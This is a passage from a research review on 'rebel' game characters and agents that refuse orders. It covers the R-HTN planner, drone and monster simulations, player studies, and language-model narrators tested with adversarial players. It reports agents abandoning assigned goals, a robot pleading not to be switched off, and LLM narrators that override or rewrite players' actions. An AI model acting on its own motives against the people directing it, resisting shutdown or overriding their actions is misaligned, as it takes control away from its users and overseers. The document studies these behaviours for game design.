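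*Evaluating Reader Comprehension of Plan-Based Stories Containing Failed Actions* (Sanghrajka and Young, 2022) reports the closest later experiment. In one of the stories, a prisoner named Dolores tries to shoot the lock off her cell door with a gun she wrongly believes is loaded. When this fails, she drops her plan and makes a new one to check the gun. She finds it empty, makes a third plan, loads it and escapes. Sanghrajka and Young, again using QUEST, found that readers could follow stories of this kind. Dolores changes her plan twice but wants to escape throughout, so the result doesn't show that readers would follow Smith from one goal to another.

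*Intentionality and Conflict in The Best Laid Plans Interactive Narrative Virtual Environment* reports a study of players rather than readers. In the adventure game *The Best Laid Plans*, NPCs have their own goals and can obstruct the player. Players recognised the NPCs' behaviour as intentional, and as conflicting with their own plans, significantly more often than in a control version. This suggests that a player could recognise open opposition from Smith. The result is less relevant to his revenge, which depends on the player not noticing until it is too late.

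## Refusing the forbidden act while still pursuing the task

Smith turns on the warden only after he runs out of ways to clear his name, and he then adopts a different goal. A character who refuses an act on moral grounds often has an easier option, which is to pursue the same goal another way. For example, a companion who won't steal an amulet can buy it instead, and the player still gets it.

R-HTN, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues published in February 2026, builds this option into the planner. Earlier rebel agents responded to a conflict by forming a new goal. An R-HTN agent keeps the goal it was given and changes the plan, and it abandons the goal only if it finds no acceptable way to reach it. Instead of motives, it has built-in rules, which it must not violate whatever the user orders. (The paper calls them "directives".)

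The researchers had drones in mind as well as games. They cite experiments in which people controlling several drones at once often failed to reroute them around newly restricted airspace, partly because they were busy with other tasks. A drone that refused to enter the restricted airspace would make up for its operator's failure to reroute it.

### Tasks, methods and actions

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner breaks a task into smaller tasks until only actions remain, which the agent can carry out directly. The instructions for breaking up a task are called a method. A task can have several methods, each with its own conditions for use (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026, *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*).

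The order to fetch the amulet needs two levels:

| Task | Method | Smaller tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch the amulet | Buy it | Go to the shop, pay the shopkeeper, take the amulet |
| Fetch the amulet | Steal it | Go to the shop, wait until the shopkeeper looks away, take the amulet |
| Go to the shop | Walk | Leave the inn, cross the square, enter the shop |

Going to the shop is a task with its own method, while paying and taking are actions. If the planner chooses to buy the amulet, the final plan has five actions: leave the inn, cross the square, enter the shop, pay, and take the amulet.

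Some game studios already use such planners. Guerrilla's *HTN Planning in Decima* describes one that makes NPCs' high-level decisions in the studio's own engine, and in *Advanced Real-Time Hierarchical Task Network*, Namiki, Mori and colleagues at the publisher Square Enix call the technique widespread in the industry. A studio could therefore add built-in rules to a familiar kind of program. But Namiki and colleagues identify replanning as the technique's fundamental problem in fast games, and an agent that keeps repairing its plan would add to the replanning. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave measuring computing time to later research.

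### Checking each step before taking it

A built-in rule is a function *δ* that takes a state *s* and returns true if the state violates the rule and false otherwise. For example, an author could represent the companion's honesty with a rule that returns true whenever the companion is carrying goods that nobody has paid for. Because the rule applies to states rather than acts, the program has to keep track of what has been paid for. R-HTN has no measure of intensity and no rebellion threshold, so stealing an apple and stealing a crown would violate this rule equally.

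The agent plans and acts in turn. It keeps a list of tasks still to do and repeats these steps:

1. If the first item is a task with a method, the agent replaces it with the smaller tasks from that method.
2. If the first item is an action, the agent tests its rules on the current state. If the state violates one, the agent repairs the list.
3. If the current state is acceptable, the agent predicts the state that the action would produce and tests the rules on that. If the predicted state violates one, the agent repairs the list.
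4. If the list has changed, the agent starts again with the new list. Otherwise, it carries out the action, observes the result and moves on to the next item.

Steps 2 and 3 are new. The rest largely follows SHOP, a 1999 planner, except that SHOP completes its plan before execution begins. R-HTN observes the world after every action, so it can respond to a hazard that has just appeared and return to a direct route once the hazard is gone.

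The algorithm doesn't specify how to repair a list. The author has to write that part, because a good repair depends on the game. For the amulet, a repair might insert a payment before the companion takes it. If the planner has chosen to steal, the companion leaves the inn, crosses the square, enters the shop and waits until the shopkeeper looks away, and none of this violates its rule. When it is about to take the amulet, it predicts that it will be carrying unpaid goods, so it pays first.

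The player gets the amulet, but the companion behaves like a thief until the last moment because the algorithm checks only one action ahead. The paper's definition of a predicted violation allows longer lookahead. A violation is predicted when *δ*(*π*ₙ(*s*)) is true, where *π*ₙ(*s*) is the state after the next *n* actions and *n* can be any whole number from 1 up. With *n* = 5, the companion would have detected at the inn that its plan ended in theft. The researchers intend to study longer lookahead, which they consider necessary where an agent can't turn back.

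They compare three agents:

- A **compliant** agent ignores the built-in rules and follows the original plan.
- A **nonadaptive** agent stops when it would break a rule and waits for a new order.
- An **adaptive** agent repairs its plan and continues, and gives up only when it has no permitted way to reach the goal.

Both the adaptive and the nonadaptive companion refuse to steal, but only the adaptive one keeps helping with the task. The nonadaptive one would stand in the shop until the player suggested something else.

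### Choosing the detour

In both of the researchers' experiments, agents move around a grid and have to avoid certain cells. When the next step would lead into one of them, the adaptive agent replaces it with

*a*\* = argmin dist(*a*(*s*), *g*), over all *a* in *A*(*s*)

Here *A*(*s*) is the set of alternative actions that break no rule, *a*(*s*) is the state after action *a*, and *g* is the destination. The distance between two cells is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them. The agent takes the permitted step that leaves it closest to its destination.

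Suppose an NPC is in column 2, row 2 of a small grid, written (2, 2), with rows numbered from the bottom. Its gold is at (5, 3). The planner proposes a step to the right, but a monster is at (3, 2).

| Step | New cell | Distance to the gold | Permitted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | (3, 2) | 2 + 1 = 3 | No, monster |
| Up | (2, 3) | 3 + 0 = 3 | Yes |
| Left | (1, 2) | 4 + 1 = 5 | Yes |
| Down | (2, 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 | Yes |

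The NPC moves up and then takes three steps to the right. It reaches the gold in four steps, the same number as the route through the monster.

The formula works less well when the obstacle is bigger. Suppose a hazard covers columns 3 and 4 in rows 2 and 3, and the NPC at (2, 2) wants to reach (6, 2), on the other side. Moving up, down or left would each leave the NPC five steps away, and the formula doesn't specify how to break a tie. Moving down leads to a clear row below the hazard. But if the NPC moves up, the hazard is still in front of it, and the permitted step that brings it closest to its destination is back down. If it moves left, its next step is back to the right. In either case, it could go back and forth until the hazard moved.

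Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave gaps between hazards so that a route always exists, but an agent whose formula considers only one step at a time may not find it. Their adaptive agents usually reached their destination, so either places where they could get stuck were uncommon or the program broke ties sensibly. A planner that compared whole routes would avoid the problem.

### A coward sent for gold

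The first experiment uses a game called MONSTER, in which a simulated player sends one NPC to collect gold. The map has 20 × 20 cells, with ten monsters and seven piles of five coins each. The NPC collects a pile by walking onto it, so it can also pick up gold on its way somewhere else. Once it reaches or abandons its first destination, the player gives it a second.

The NPC and each monster start with 10 health points. If they meet in the same cell, they fight to the death, and each die roll takes a point from one or the other with equal probability. The NPC therefore has an even chance of winning its first fight. These rules imply that an NPC that wins has about 3.5 points left on average and about a 6% chance of surviving a second fight against a monster with all 10 points.

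The adaptive NPC's only built-in rule is not to share a cell with a monster. The NPC, which the researchers call a coward, walks around any monster in its path and abandons the order if there is a monster on the gold.

Monsters stay where they are until they vanish and reappear elsewhere. The researchers varied the probability of this from 0 to 50% per turn, in steps of 5 points, and ran 100 episodes for each type of agent at each of the 11 settings. These were the results:

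| | Compliant | Nonadaptive | Adaptive (coward) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals achieved | Slightly more than nonadaptive | Fewest | Most |
| Gold collected | Similar to nonadaptive | Similar to compliant | Most |
| Deaths | In more than half of episodes | None | None |
| Rule violations per episode | Close to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The compliant NPC loses gold when it dies, and the nonadaptive NPC loses gold when it gives up. The coward does better than both because it gives up only if a monster is on the gold, and even then it survives and can receive another order.

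Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare their agents to a guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into a busy road and waits until it is safe to cross. The coward gives up too readily because it doesn't wait. At the highest setting, a monster moves every two turns on average, so an NPC that waited briefly near the gold could often have collected it.

### Drones and red zones

The other experiment, O-RESCHU, is adapted from a simulator for studying how operators cope with several drones. Five drones start in the same cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and a simulated user sends each to a different destination. Ten red zones of 2 × 2 cells replace the monsters. They represent hazards such as bad weather, which the drones are forbidden to enter. The researchers again ran 100 episodes for each type of agent at each of the same 11 settings.

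Each drone has 38 points of energy, enough to fly between opposite corners of the grid. A normal step uses one point, but a step into, out of or within a red zone uses 20. A drone stops when it runs out of energy.

| Average per episode | Compliant | Nonadaptive | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destinations reached, out of 5 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2.5 | 4 to 4.5 |
| Energy used by all five drones | 140 to 160 | Least | About half as much as compliant |
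| Rule violations | 4 to 6 | 0 | 0 |

The adaptive drones missed some destinations because a red zone had appeared there, and others because the drones ran out of energy on a detour. The compliant drones did slightly better when the zones moved more often, since a zone in their path might be gone by the time they arrived.

Energy use explains much of the difference. Entering and leaving a red zone takes 40 points, and a drone has only 38, so a compliant drone that flies into a zone can rarely get past it unless the zone moves away first. Breaking the rule is therefore also a bad way to complete the task in this world, and a drone whose only goal was to reach its destination would avoid red zones too.

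Fighting monsters is also a bad way to collect gold, because an NPC that walks into one has at most an even chance of surviving to collect more. Neither experiment includes a rule like honesty, which costs the companion fifty coins and gains the player nothing. Obeying such a rule should make an agent worse at its task, and a later simulation by the same researchers supports this. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), a rescue vehicle that ignored hazards completed every assigned rescue when crossing them took no extra time, while one that avoided them completed 81%.

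### Why nobody broke a rule

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues predicted that the nonadaptive and adaptive agents would never violate a rule, and they count the absence of violations in both experiments as confirmation. But this result follows almost entirely from the design. Each agent starts in a safe cell and checks the next cell before each step, entering only if it has no hazard. Hazards can reappear anywhere except on top of an agent, so a safe agent stays safe even if it does nothing. Only a programming error could make an agent break the rule. The absence of violations therefore shows that the program works, and the informative result is how many goals the adaptive agents still achieve.

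The experiments also barely test half of the checking procedure. Step 2 of the algorithm checks whether the agent is already violating a rule, and these agents never are. That check would matter for a more convincing coward. The current coward avoids sharing a cell with a monster but will walk past one in the next cell. An author might extend the rule to neighbouring cells, but monsters can appear there without warning, so the coward would sometimes violate the rule through no fault of its own. It would then need a procedure for getting away.

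Stopping is also always safe on these maps, which makes refusal easy. Refusal would be harder if a companion had one rule against entering a monster's cell and another against leaving the player's side. If the player ran past a monster in a narrow tunnel, the companion would have to break the first rule by following or the second by standing still.

When an agent faces violations of several rules, R-HTN has no principled way to choose between them, and the agent responds to one arbitrarily. The printed algorithm goes through the rules in order and repairs the task list for the first violation it finds, so the order in which an author entered the rules could determine whether the companion is loyal or cowardly. The 2014 proposal left a similar gap, since a threshold doesn't determine which of two strong motives should prevail. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues plan to look for a better method in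 research on how people reason about moral conflicts.

The experiments provide no evidence about believability, because no one played or watched the game; a program picked the destinations at random. The researchers conclude that the agents' performance fits their traits, but they wrote the adaptive agent's rule themselves and labeled the resulting behavior cowardice. A player who saw the compliant NPC repeatedly walk into monsters might just as well call it brave.

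### Repairing the plan or replacing the goal

Planners repaired plans long before R-HTN. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes work from 2006 showing that repairing a plan can be faster than planning from scratch and change less of the original. Researchers call the similarity between the old and new plans stability. In a story, stability would help the player recognise that the companion is still carrying out the order.

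R-HTN can begin repairing a plan when the next action is possible but would break the companion's own rule, whereas ordinary repair begins when something makes the plan impossible, such as a locked shop door.

The size of the repair also differs. SHOPFixer, one of the three programs that Zaidins and colleagues compare, searches the rest of the plan for the part that will fail and rebuilds that part of the hierarchy. In R-HTN's experiments, the adaptive agent replaces a single step and continues planning from wherever it ends up. Replacing one step is adequate for walking around a monster, but for the amulet, rebuilding the whole "steal it" branch at the inn would be better than correcting its last action in the shop.

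Repairing the plan doesn't help when the goal itself is the problem, as when the player orders the companion to have an innocent shopkeeper imprisoned. If an author added a rule against any state in which she is in prison, the companion would give up the order. But it would not go to warn her, because R-HTN can repair or abandon a plan but has no step for forming a new goal, such as preventing her imprisonment.

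An agent could use both methods. Rizzo and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent whose goal runs into trouble can repair the plan, make a different one, postpone the goal, form a new goal, or drop the old one. They built an agent that handles several of these stages with a single HTN planner. In one of their examples, a boat surveying island coasts after a tsunami finds a survivor. It forms the goal of rescuing that person and places it above the survey on a stack, then returns to the survey after the rescue.

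Their boat isn't a rebel, since nobody would object to the rescue. But the stack would suit the companion who, on the way to the shop, sees a pickpocket rob a pilgrim. The companion could chase the thief, return the purse and then resume its errand, so the player would lose some time but not the amulet.

### When a detour counts as rebellion

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding red zones may not require a special capacity to rebel. A programmer could make it an ordinary safety constraint, and any planner that respected constraints would route the drone around the zones. They suggest that a drone would be rebelling if it concluded it had to cross a red zone to avoid a crash. But that drone would be disobeying the designer who wrote the rule, which R-HTN's adaptive agent can't do because it never considers a step that breaks a rule.

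In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish norms, which an agent can violate, from constraints, which it can't. They define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm. The built-in rule works as a constraint on the coward. The norm is that the coward should do what the player orders, so the coward disobeys only if it breaks that norm.

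Whether an NPC rebels when it refuses an act but still pursues the task depends on what the player ordered. Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, define rebel agents as able to reject the goals assigned to them or the associated courses of action. A player who orders an NPC to fetch some gold has assigned a goal but no route, so an NPC that walks around a monster has rejected neither. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, give the example of an intelligent cane that directs its user away from a blocked route. This is closer to disobedience because the user had chosen the route.

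The same detour can therefore be obedience in one game and rebellion in another. If the player says "fetch the gold", going around the monster is a good way to do it. If the player says "go straight at that monster and draw it away from me", an NPC that goes around has refused the order, even if it later comes back with the gold. The drones fall in between, because their user expects them to take the shortest path but orders them only to reach a destination.

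By this standard, the clearest rebellion in either experiment is the coward's decision to abandon gold that has a monster on it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also call this rebellion, but they report only how many goals the coward achieved, not how many it refused. The drone results combine destinations the drones refused to enter with those they couldn't reach before their energy ran out. Counting abandoned orders separately would show how often these agents rebel rather than just find a safer way to obey.

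## What players notice and whether refusal makes a character believable

Players might see an NPC that leaves gold on the ground because a monster is standing on it as cowardly, sensible or broken. R-HTN's experiments had no audience, so they don't show which. Earlier work on rebel agents has the same gap. Aha and Coman argue that an agent that asserts itself convincingly encourages people to treat it as having beliefs, desires and goals, but they did not test this with players, and no direct test by anyone else has turned up.

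A direct test could compare players' believability ratings for four versions of the companion whom the player orders to steal an amulet. Two versions would have behaved honestly in earlier scenes, and two would have picked pockets. In each pair, one would steal the amulet and one would refuse. If believability depends on consistency, refusing should make the honest companion more believable and the pickpocket less so. If refusing raised both ratings, players might enjoy defiance whatever the character. If it lowered both, they might care more about obedience than about character.

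### Soldiers who surrender

*Breaking players' expectations* (Poivet, Pelachaud and Auvray, 2025) is the closest study of consistency in a game. It used characters from a Ubisoft military shooter. In the first experiment, 102 players, 91 of them men, watched four silent videos of a main character walking down a corridor towards an NPC. The NPC looked like a soldier or a civilian, and either attacked or surrendered. Players of such games expect soldiers to attack and civilians to surrender, so the videos with a surrendering soldier or an attacking civilian broke their expectations.

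Players rated NPCs whose behavior did not match their appearance as less intelligent, less predictable and harder to understand. The mismatch had a large effect on predictability, accounting for about 24% of the variation in those ratings.

In the second experiment, participants played two missions before watching the videos. One group met only aggressive soldiers and submissive civilians, another met only submissive soldiers and aggressive civilians, and a third met an unpredictable mixture. Overall, participants again found the unexpected NPCs less understandable, but they also rated them as having stronger personalities and paid more attention to them. The effect on personality ratings was small, explaining about 1% of the variation, and it depended on what people had played. Participants who had met only conventional soldiers and civilians saw more personality in the exceptions, while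 those who had met the mixture saw no difference.

This suggests that defiance stands out most in a character, such as a rebel agent, that usually does what the player expects. A companion that refused orders at random would be more like the mixture, and players might stop looking for a reason for its refusals.

But it isn't obvious which of these NPCs an honest companion resembles. When it refuses to steal, it breaks the player's expectation that companions obey but confirms the expectation that this one is honest. Poivet and colleagues varied only whether NPCs fitted a stereotype, and their participants knew nothing about any individual soldier. A player who had heard a soldier talk about deserting for an hour might find his surrender understandable.

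Characters that never act on their own initiative seem to lose some believability. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) reports that suspects in a virtual-reality game scored above 7.5 for behaviour, social relationships and intelligence, but only 5.74 for personality and 5.34 for agency, their lowest score. The suspects stood still and did nothing unprompted. However, the study had no active suspects for comparison, and an NPC can show initiative without disobeying anyone.

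### A robot that built the tower

Better evidence about disobedience comes from robotics. Briggs and Scheutz, in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, describe three experiments with a small humanoid robot. As the participant came in, the robot placed the last can on a red tower, raised its arms in triumph, and said it was very proud of the tower, which had taken a long time to build. The participant then had to order the robot to knock down towers. Knocking down one was enough to complete the task, but the instructions said that more would be better.

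In the first experiment, the robot obeyed every order from ten of the participants. It objected when the other ten told it to destroy the red tower. It first said that it had just built the tower, then that it had worked hard on it. At the third order, it begged them to stop, knelt and made sobbing noises. At the fourth, it walked slowly towards the tower with its head down.

All ten participants in the first group had the red tower knocked down, compared with six of the ten who met protest. Briggs and Scheutz report *p* = 0.043, but from a one-sided test, which only looks for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.087, so the result is weaker than it looks. The two groups' ratings, on scales from 1 to 9, differed more clearly:

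| Average rating | Obedient robot | Protesting robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much the robot understood | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| How far it seemed to disobey | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| How cooperative it was | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| How comfortable the participant felt giving the order | 8.5 | 5.0 |

The first row is the best available evidence for the argument from consistency. Both groups met a robot that seemed proud of its tower. In one group, the robot then destroyed the tower without complaint, much as an honest companion might steal on request, and participants thought it understood far less than the robot that protested. A simpler explanation is that the protesting robot said more about the situation, which gave participants more evidence that it understood. It might have earned the same rating if it had cheerfully discussed the tower while knocking it down.

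Understanding is also only one part of believability. Briggs and Scheutz distinguish four things that people might mean by calling a robot's behaviour believable:

- They respond to it as they would to a more sophisticated agent.
- They feel what they would feel if a person or animal behaved that way.
- They can recognise what the behaviour is meant to be, such as crying.
- They think the robot really has the mental states it displays.

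The robot's protest clearly had some of the intended effect. Participants felt less comfortable, and some tried to bargain with the robot even though their instructions listed only four commands it understood. One offered to help it rebuild the tower. There was much less evidence that people had to believe the robot was distressed before they would spare the tower. That is good news for game designers, because players may not need to believe a character has a mind to respond to it, just as audiences can respond to Bugs Bunny without thinking he has one.

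In the second experiment, the robot protested to all 13 participants. Those who insisted on destroying the tower were more likely to think that somebody was controlling the robot remotely, which the experimenter was in fact doing from outside the room. People may have found it easier to overrule a robot they thought was remotely controlled, or they may have decided that it was remotely controlled after making it cry.

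In the third experiment, the robot that protested had only watched another robot build the tower. Seven of 14 participants still had the tower knocked down, a proportion not significantly different from that in the second experiment. Participants rated this robot as more autonomous than the one that defended its own work, perhaps because it seemed to care about another robot's work. They also thought it understood less, which is harder to explain.

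*Popular Science*'s "Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots" describes a separate experiment in which a robot begged 43 people not to switch it off. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot said nothing.

These experiments show that an objection can change what people do, but the tower robot always knocked the tower down if a participant repeated the order often enough. An author whose plot requires an order to be carried out could use the same pattern, for example by having a loyal guard argue before opening the castle gate. The experiments are weaker evidence about a companion who never gives in. The participants also had little to lose by sparing a tower of cans, whereas a player may need the amulet.

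### Games that take control away

In some commercial games, players have to deal with characters who disobey them. In *Darkest Dungeon*, by Red Hook Studios, the player leads a party of heroes through dungeons and chooses their actions. Its designers, Sigman and Bourassa (2015), wanted it to matter whether a hero is willing to fight, in addition to the usual question of whether the hero is able to.

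Each hero has a stress meter, which rises after events such as critical hits from enemies. When it reaches 100, the game tests the hero's resolve. According to The Gemsbok, a blog that criticises the system, the base chance of failure is 75%. A hero who fails develops an affliction, such as hopelessness or paranoia, and begins to act without orders. A hopeless hero may give up fighting, a masochistic one may refuse healing, and a selfish one may keep treasure for themselves. A hero who passes becomes unusually effective for a while.

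The stress limit resembles a rebellion threshold, but crossing it only makes refusal likely. Like the bot's mood in Coman and Muñoz-Avila's 2015 design, stress also need not be related to the order. A hero refuses healing because they have been through too much, not because healing offends a principle. Refusals can still become characteristic of a hero, because the game records each hero's past afflictions and makes the same ones more likely to return.

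Sigman and Bourassa deliberately made the player uncomfortable, but they also made it very clear what was happening. They had planned to keep stress vague, then decided that players needed to see the meter and every change to it. A banner announces the test of resolve. An afflicted hero nearly always says something before disobeying that fits both their class and their affliction, and a symbol above the hero's head shows that the player isn't in control. The designers withheld only the full list of what each affliction can do, so that players would learn it by watching.

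Heroes can also disappear for a time if they go on a bender while drinking in town to reduce stress. The designers say they enjoyed reading angry tweets from players who had lost their favourite hero this way. The game was a finalist for the grand prize at the Independent Games Festival, according to NYU Game Center. That is a sign of general success, but it doesn't show whether players liked the disobedience or tolerated it for the sake of the rest of the game.

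*The Last Guardian* (2016) gives the player less control from the start. The player is a small boy who depends on Trico, a huge creature that looks part cat and part bird. The boy can call and point, but Trico may be hungry, frightened or distracted, and can take a long time to respond. PSU's *New The Last Guardian details emerge, 2016 release re-confirmed* reports that the game's director, Fumito Ueda, said a creature that did everything the player told it to "wouldn't be enjoyable". GamingBolt's *The Last Guardian Dev Still “Fine-Tuning Trico’s Behaviours”, “Lot of Learning” Involved* (2016) quotes an interview in which he also described an animal that the player can't control at all as a nuisance, and said three months before the planned release that his team was still adjusting the balance between obedience and independence.

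Bashore, in *'The Last Guardian' Is a Giant Puppy Training Simulator*, called the game one of the most frustrating he had seen in years and the bond between boy and animal one of the most believable. Other critics admired the bond but thought that waiting for Trico made the game worse to play. The game later won the grand prize for entertainment at the Japan Media Arts Festival.

A character can therefore be believable without being enjoyable. A player may fully accept that Trico is behaving like an animal and still want it to hurry up. Losing control also seems to be unpleasant in itself. Poivet and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with a simple ball game in which the program sometimes threw the ball for the participants. Their bodies responded much as people's bodies do to unpleasant events. A study of rebellious companions would need to measure frustration separately from believability,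 since a single question about how good the character was would mix the two.

### Refusal or fault

Some players took Trico's disobedience for a design flaw or a glitch rather than animal behavior, according to GamesRadar's *The Last Guardian's Trico is gaming's perfect pet*, although Ueda had intended it. The mistake was reasonable, because a creature that ignores a command out of fear and one that ignores it because of a programming error may both just stand there.

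The more reasonable a rebel agent is, the less often it refuses, and the more likely the player is to mistake its refusals for faults. Suppose NPCs fail to carry out 5% of orders because of faults, such as getting stuck behind a table, and a companion refuses another 2% on principle. If the player orders it to rob a shopkeeper and it stands still, the chance that it is refusing is only 2 / (5 + 2), or about 29%. If it refused just 0.5% of orders, the chance would be 0.5 / 5.5, or about 9%. But if it shakes its head and says that it won't rob her, the player can tell that it is refusing, because faults hardly ever produce a suitable line of dialogue.

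A refusal can still look mechanical. In the games that Warpefelt and colleagues studied, NPCs who enforced social rules often seemed stilted, as if a single mind were directing all of them. If every honest character refused every forbidden act with the same line, they would probably seem stilted too. *Darkest Dungeon* partly avoids this by giving a selfish grave robber different lines from a selfish bounty hunter.

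Designers can also show the character's mood. The 2015 bot's console messages would have done this, and Trico's eyes change colour with its mood. Aha and Coman suggest that an agent could start showing emotion before it refuses and continue afterwards. A companion who slowed down on the way to the shop would give the player time to reconsider the order. If the companion showed only its mood, though, the player wouldn't know whether it objected to the theft, disliked the shopkeeper or was afraid of the dark.

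*Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) proposes that any agent able to rebel should also be able to explain why. Its example is a drone that has to deliver a package across a lake and fly home. The drone's remote operator expects it to fly straight across, but it considers flying over water dangerous and goes around. If the operator asks whether it was pursuing another goal, the drone can say no and explain that it was avoiding the water.

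In another version, the operator knows that the drone avoids water. A fire blocks its usual route around the lake, so it turns back and goes around the other side. After the delivery, it is short of fuel, so it flies home over the lake. To the operator, it appears to have wandered off and then ignored its preference for avoiding water. Its motives never changed, but the operator doesn't know about the fire or the fuel. A story character could look inconsistent for the same reason. If the honest companion takes the amulet because it has learned that the shopkeeper stole it from the player, the player needs to know that too.

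The drone abandons its order in only one version, in which it sees a car crash and takes a victim to hospital. Dannenhauer and colleagues warn that once people know an agent can rebel, they may suspect rebellion whenever it does something unexpected. This is the reverse of what happened with Trico. A player who has seen the companion refuse once may mistake a real fault for another refusal, and waste time trying to persuade an NPC when it is stuck behind a table.

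Giving a true reason for refusing takes more than a line of dialogue. A goal-driven agent may have changed its goal because an action failed, it misjudged the cause, or it ranked one goal above another. Dannenhauer and colleagues propose that the agent give a short reason first, then details if the person asks. To do this, it has to keep a record of its decisions and perhaps the plans it rejected, which could be numerous after hundreds of actions. It usually can't prove that no acceptable plan exists, so a companion that says there is no honest way to get the amulet means only that it has found none. The researchers did not build such an agent or test the explanations on anyone.

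It is also unclear how much the reason itself matters. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz repeated the tower experiment with 42 students. Half heard the robot's protests and half read them on a laptop, where a sad-face emoticon replaced the sobbing. The tower fell for 13 of the 21 who heard the robot and 10 of the 21 who read its messages, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that speech is probably slightly more persuasive, but in their experiment the spoken protests failed more often than the written ones.

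The robot gave both groups the same reasons for refusing. Briggs and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a third group, whose robot refused without giving reasons. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether participants spared the tower because the robot had worked hard on it or because the robot protested. The third group would be especially useful for game design because it would show how often people mistake an unexplained refusal for a fault.

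A character's explanation also has to suit the story, so it may need to be delayed or false. A drone should tell its operator the truth as soon as it can, but Smith's revenge on the warden depends on secrecy. He can blame the errors in the accounts on his poor arithmetic until the scheme collapses, and only then tell the warden the real reason.

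## Whether language-model characters keep their motives under player pressure

Smith, the prisoner who secretly ruins the warden's scheme, needs a convincing lie for any question the warden might ask, and no author can write all those lies in advance. A language model, a program that continues a text piece by piece, can invent them during play, so many newer systems use one to play the characters. The author describes a character in ordinary language, and the player can type anything to it, including an argument that the character should give up its motives.

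### A character made of text

The author usually creates the character with a prompt, which is text given to the model before the player's first words. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues use a prompt that casts the model as an expert actor, names the character, and gives its profile and the scene. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) pairs each of the *Dungeons & Dragons* alignments with a motive of wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed. The definition of wealth begins "If it has value, you must have it." A prompt in *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems* (2026) requires everything an NPC says or does to fit its personality, motivations, emotional state and past behaviour, which is more or less the consistency the Oz group demanded.

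In the symbolic designs, a program compares an order with the character's motives and produces a result that the rest of the system can use. A language model with only a prompt has no such step. The player's order is more text after the character's profile, and the model writes a plausible continuation. A conflict between the order and the profile affects the outcome only if the profile influences the reply strongly enough to produce a refusal. The author has no measure of the conflict's intensity and no rebellion threshold to adjust, so if an honest companion steals too readily, the author can only reword the profile and try again.

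Training also gives the model habits, such as helpfulness, that the author didn't write into the character and may not want. A companion's reply can therefore reflect the character's honesty, the model's trained helpfulness, or both.

### Keeping a story intact for a hundred turns

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can preserve a story while a player tries to break it. Their benchmark, NCP-Bench, turns the plots of 100 films into games. The player plays one character, and the model under test narrates, describing the world and speaking for all the other characters. Each game has starting facts, a sequence of plot steps, and commitments. A commitment might require something to stay true, one event to precede another, or a goal to be achieved by the end.

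Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as a difficult player who made accusations without evidence or tried to skip ahead. In one illustration, the player is Tony Stark at the start of *Iron Man* and announces that he is flying away in armour he hasn't built yet. A narrator that lets him take off contradicts the facts and the order of the plot. Gemini also checked every reply for conflicts, and a game ended at the first confirmed one or after 100 turns.

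| Narrator | Average turns | Games ending with a contradicted fact | Games ending with a broken plot commitment | Games ending with the player's action ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

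A single reply could contain several conflicts. GPT-5.2's games lasted longest, with 42 of 100 still going after 20 turns. Its result in the last column is the worst only because longer games gave it more chances to fail. It ignored the player in about 0.9% of turns, compared with 3.8% for Kimi-K2.5.

A narrator can also last many turns without advancing the plot. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns of *Iron Man* but completed only one of its 13 plot steps. A human narrator completed all 13 in 19 turns. That result comes from one person and one film, but it shows that the task is possible. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

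Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini a cooperative player. Games lasted about twice as long, and the per-turn rate of broken plot commitments fell to about a sixth. Contradicted facts fell by only a little more than half and still ended 56 of the 100 games. The model therefore contradicts facts even without player pressure, while its adherence to the plot depends much more on the player's cooperation. The researchers suggest that models tend to accommodate a player's claims even when they conflict with the established story, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

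NCP-Bench doesn't score characters' motives. An author could write a motive as a commitment, for example that the castle guard stays loyal until he hears from his brother. A narrator that gives in to player pressure on the plot would probably give in on the motive too.

Some narrators made the opposite mistake and protected the plot by overriding the player. Their prompt encouraged this by making the current plot step the highest priority, above carrying out the player's attempts. The rules allowed a narrator to block an action as long as it acknowledged the attempt and explained the result. In the *Predator* game, the player started a ship's self-destruct sequence and activated the escape pod. The narrator replied that the sequence had halted to await confirmation and that the pod was dormant, without giving a reason for either. In *From Russia with Love*, the narrator went beyond blocking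 an action and made the player's own character disobey. The player sent a message, and the narrator wrote that the player had deleted it unsent.

Adding HiAgent, a system for summarising earlier events, to GPT-4o-mini reduced the share of games with broken plot commitments from 26% to 4%, but increased the share with ignored actions from 13% to 38%. The researchers suspect that the summaries lose details of what the player was trying to do.

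### A new motivation for every scene

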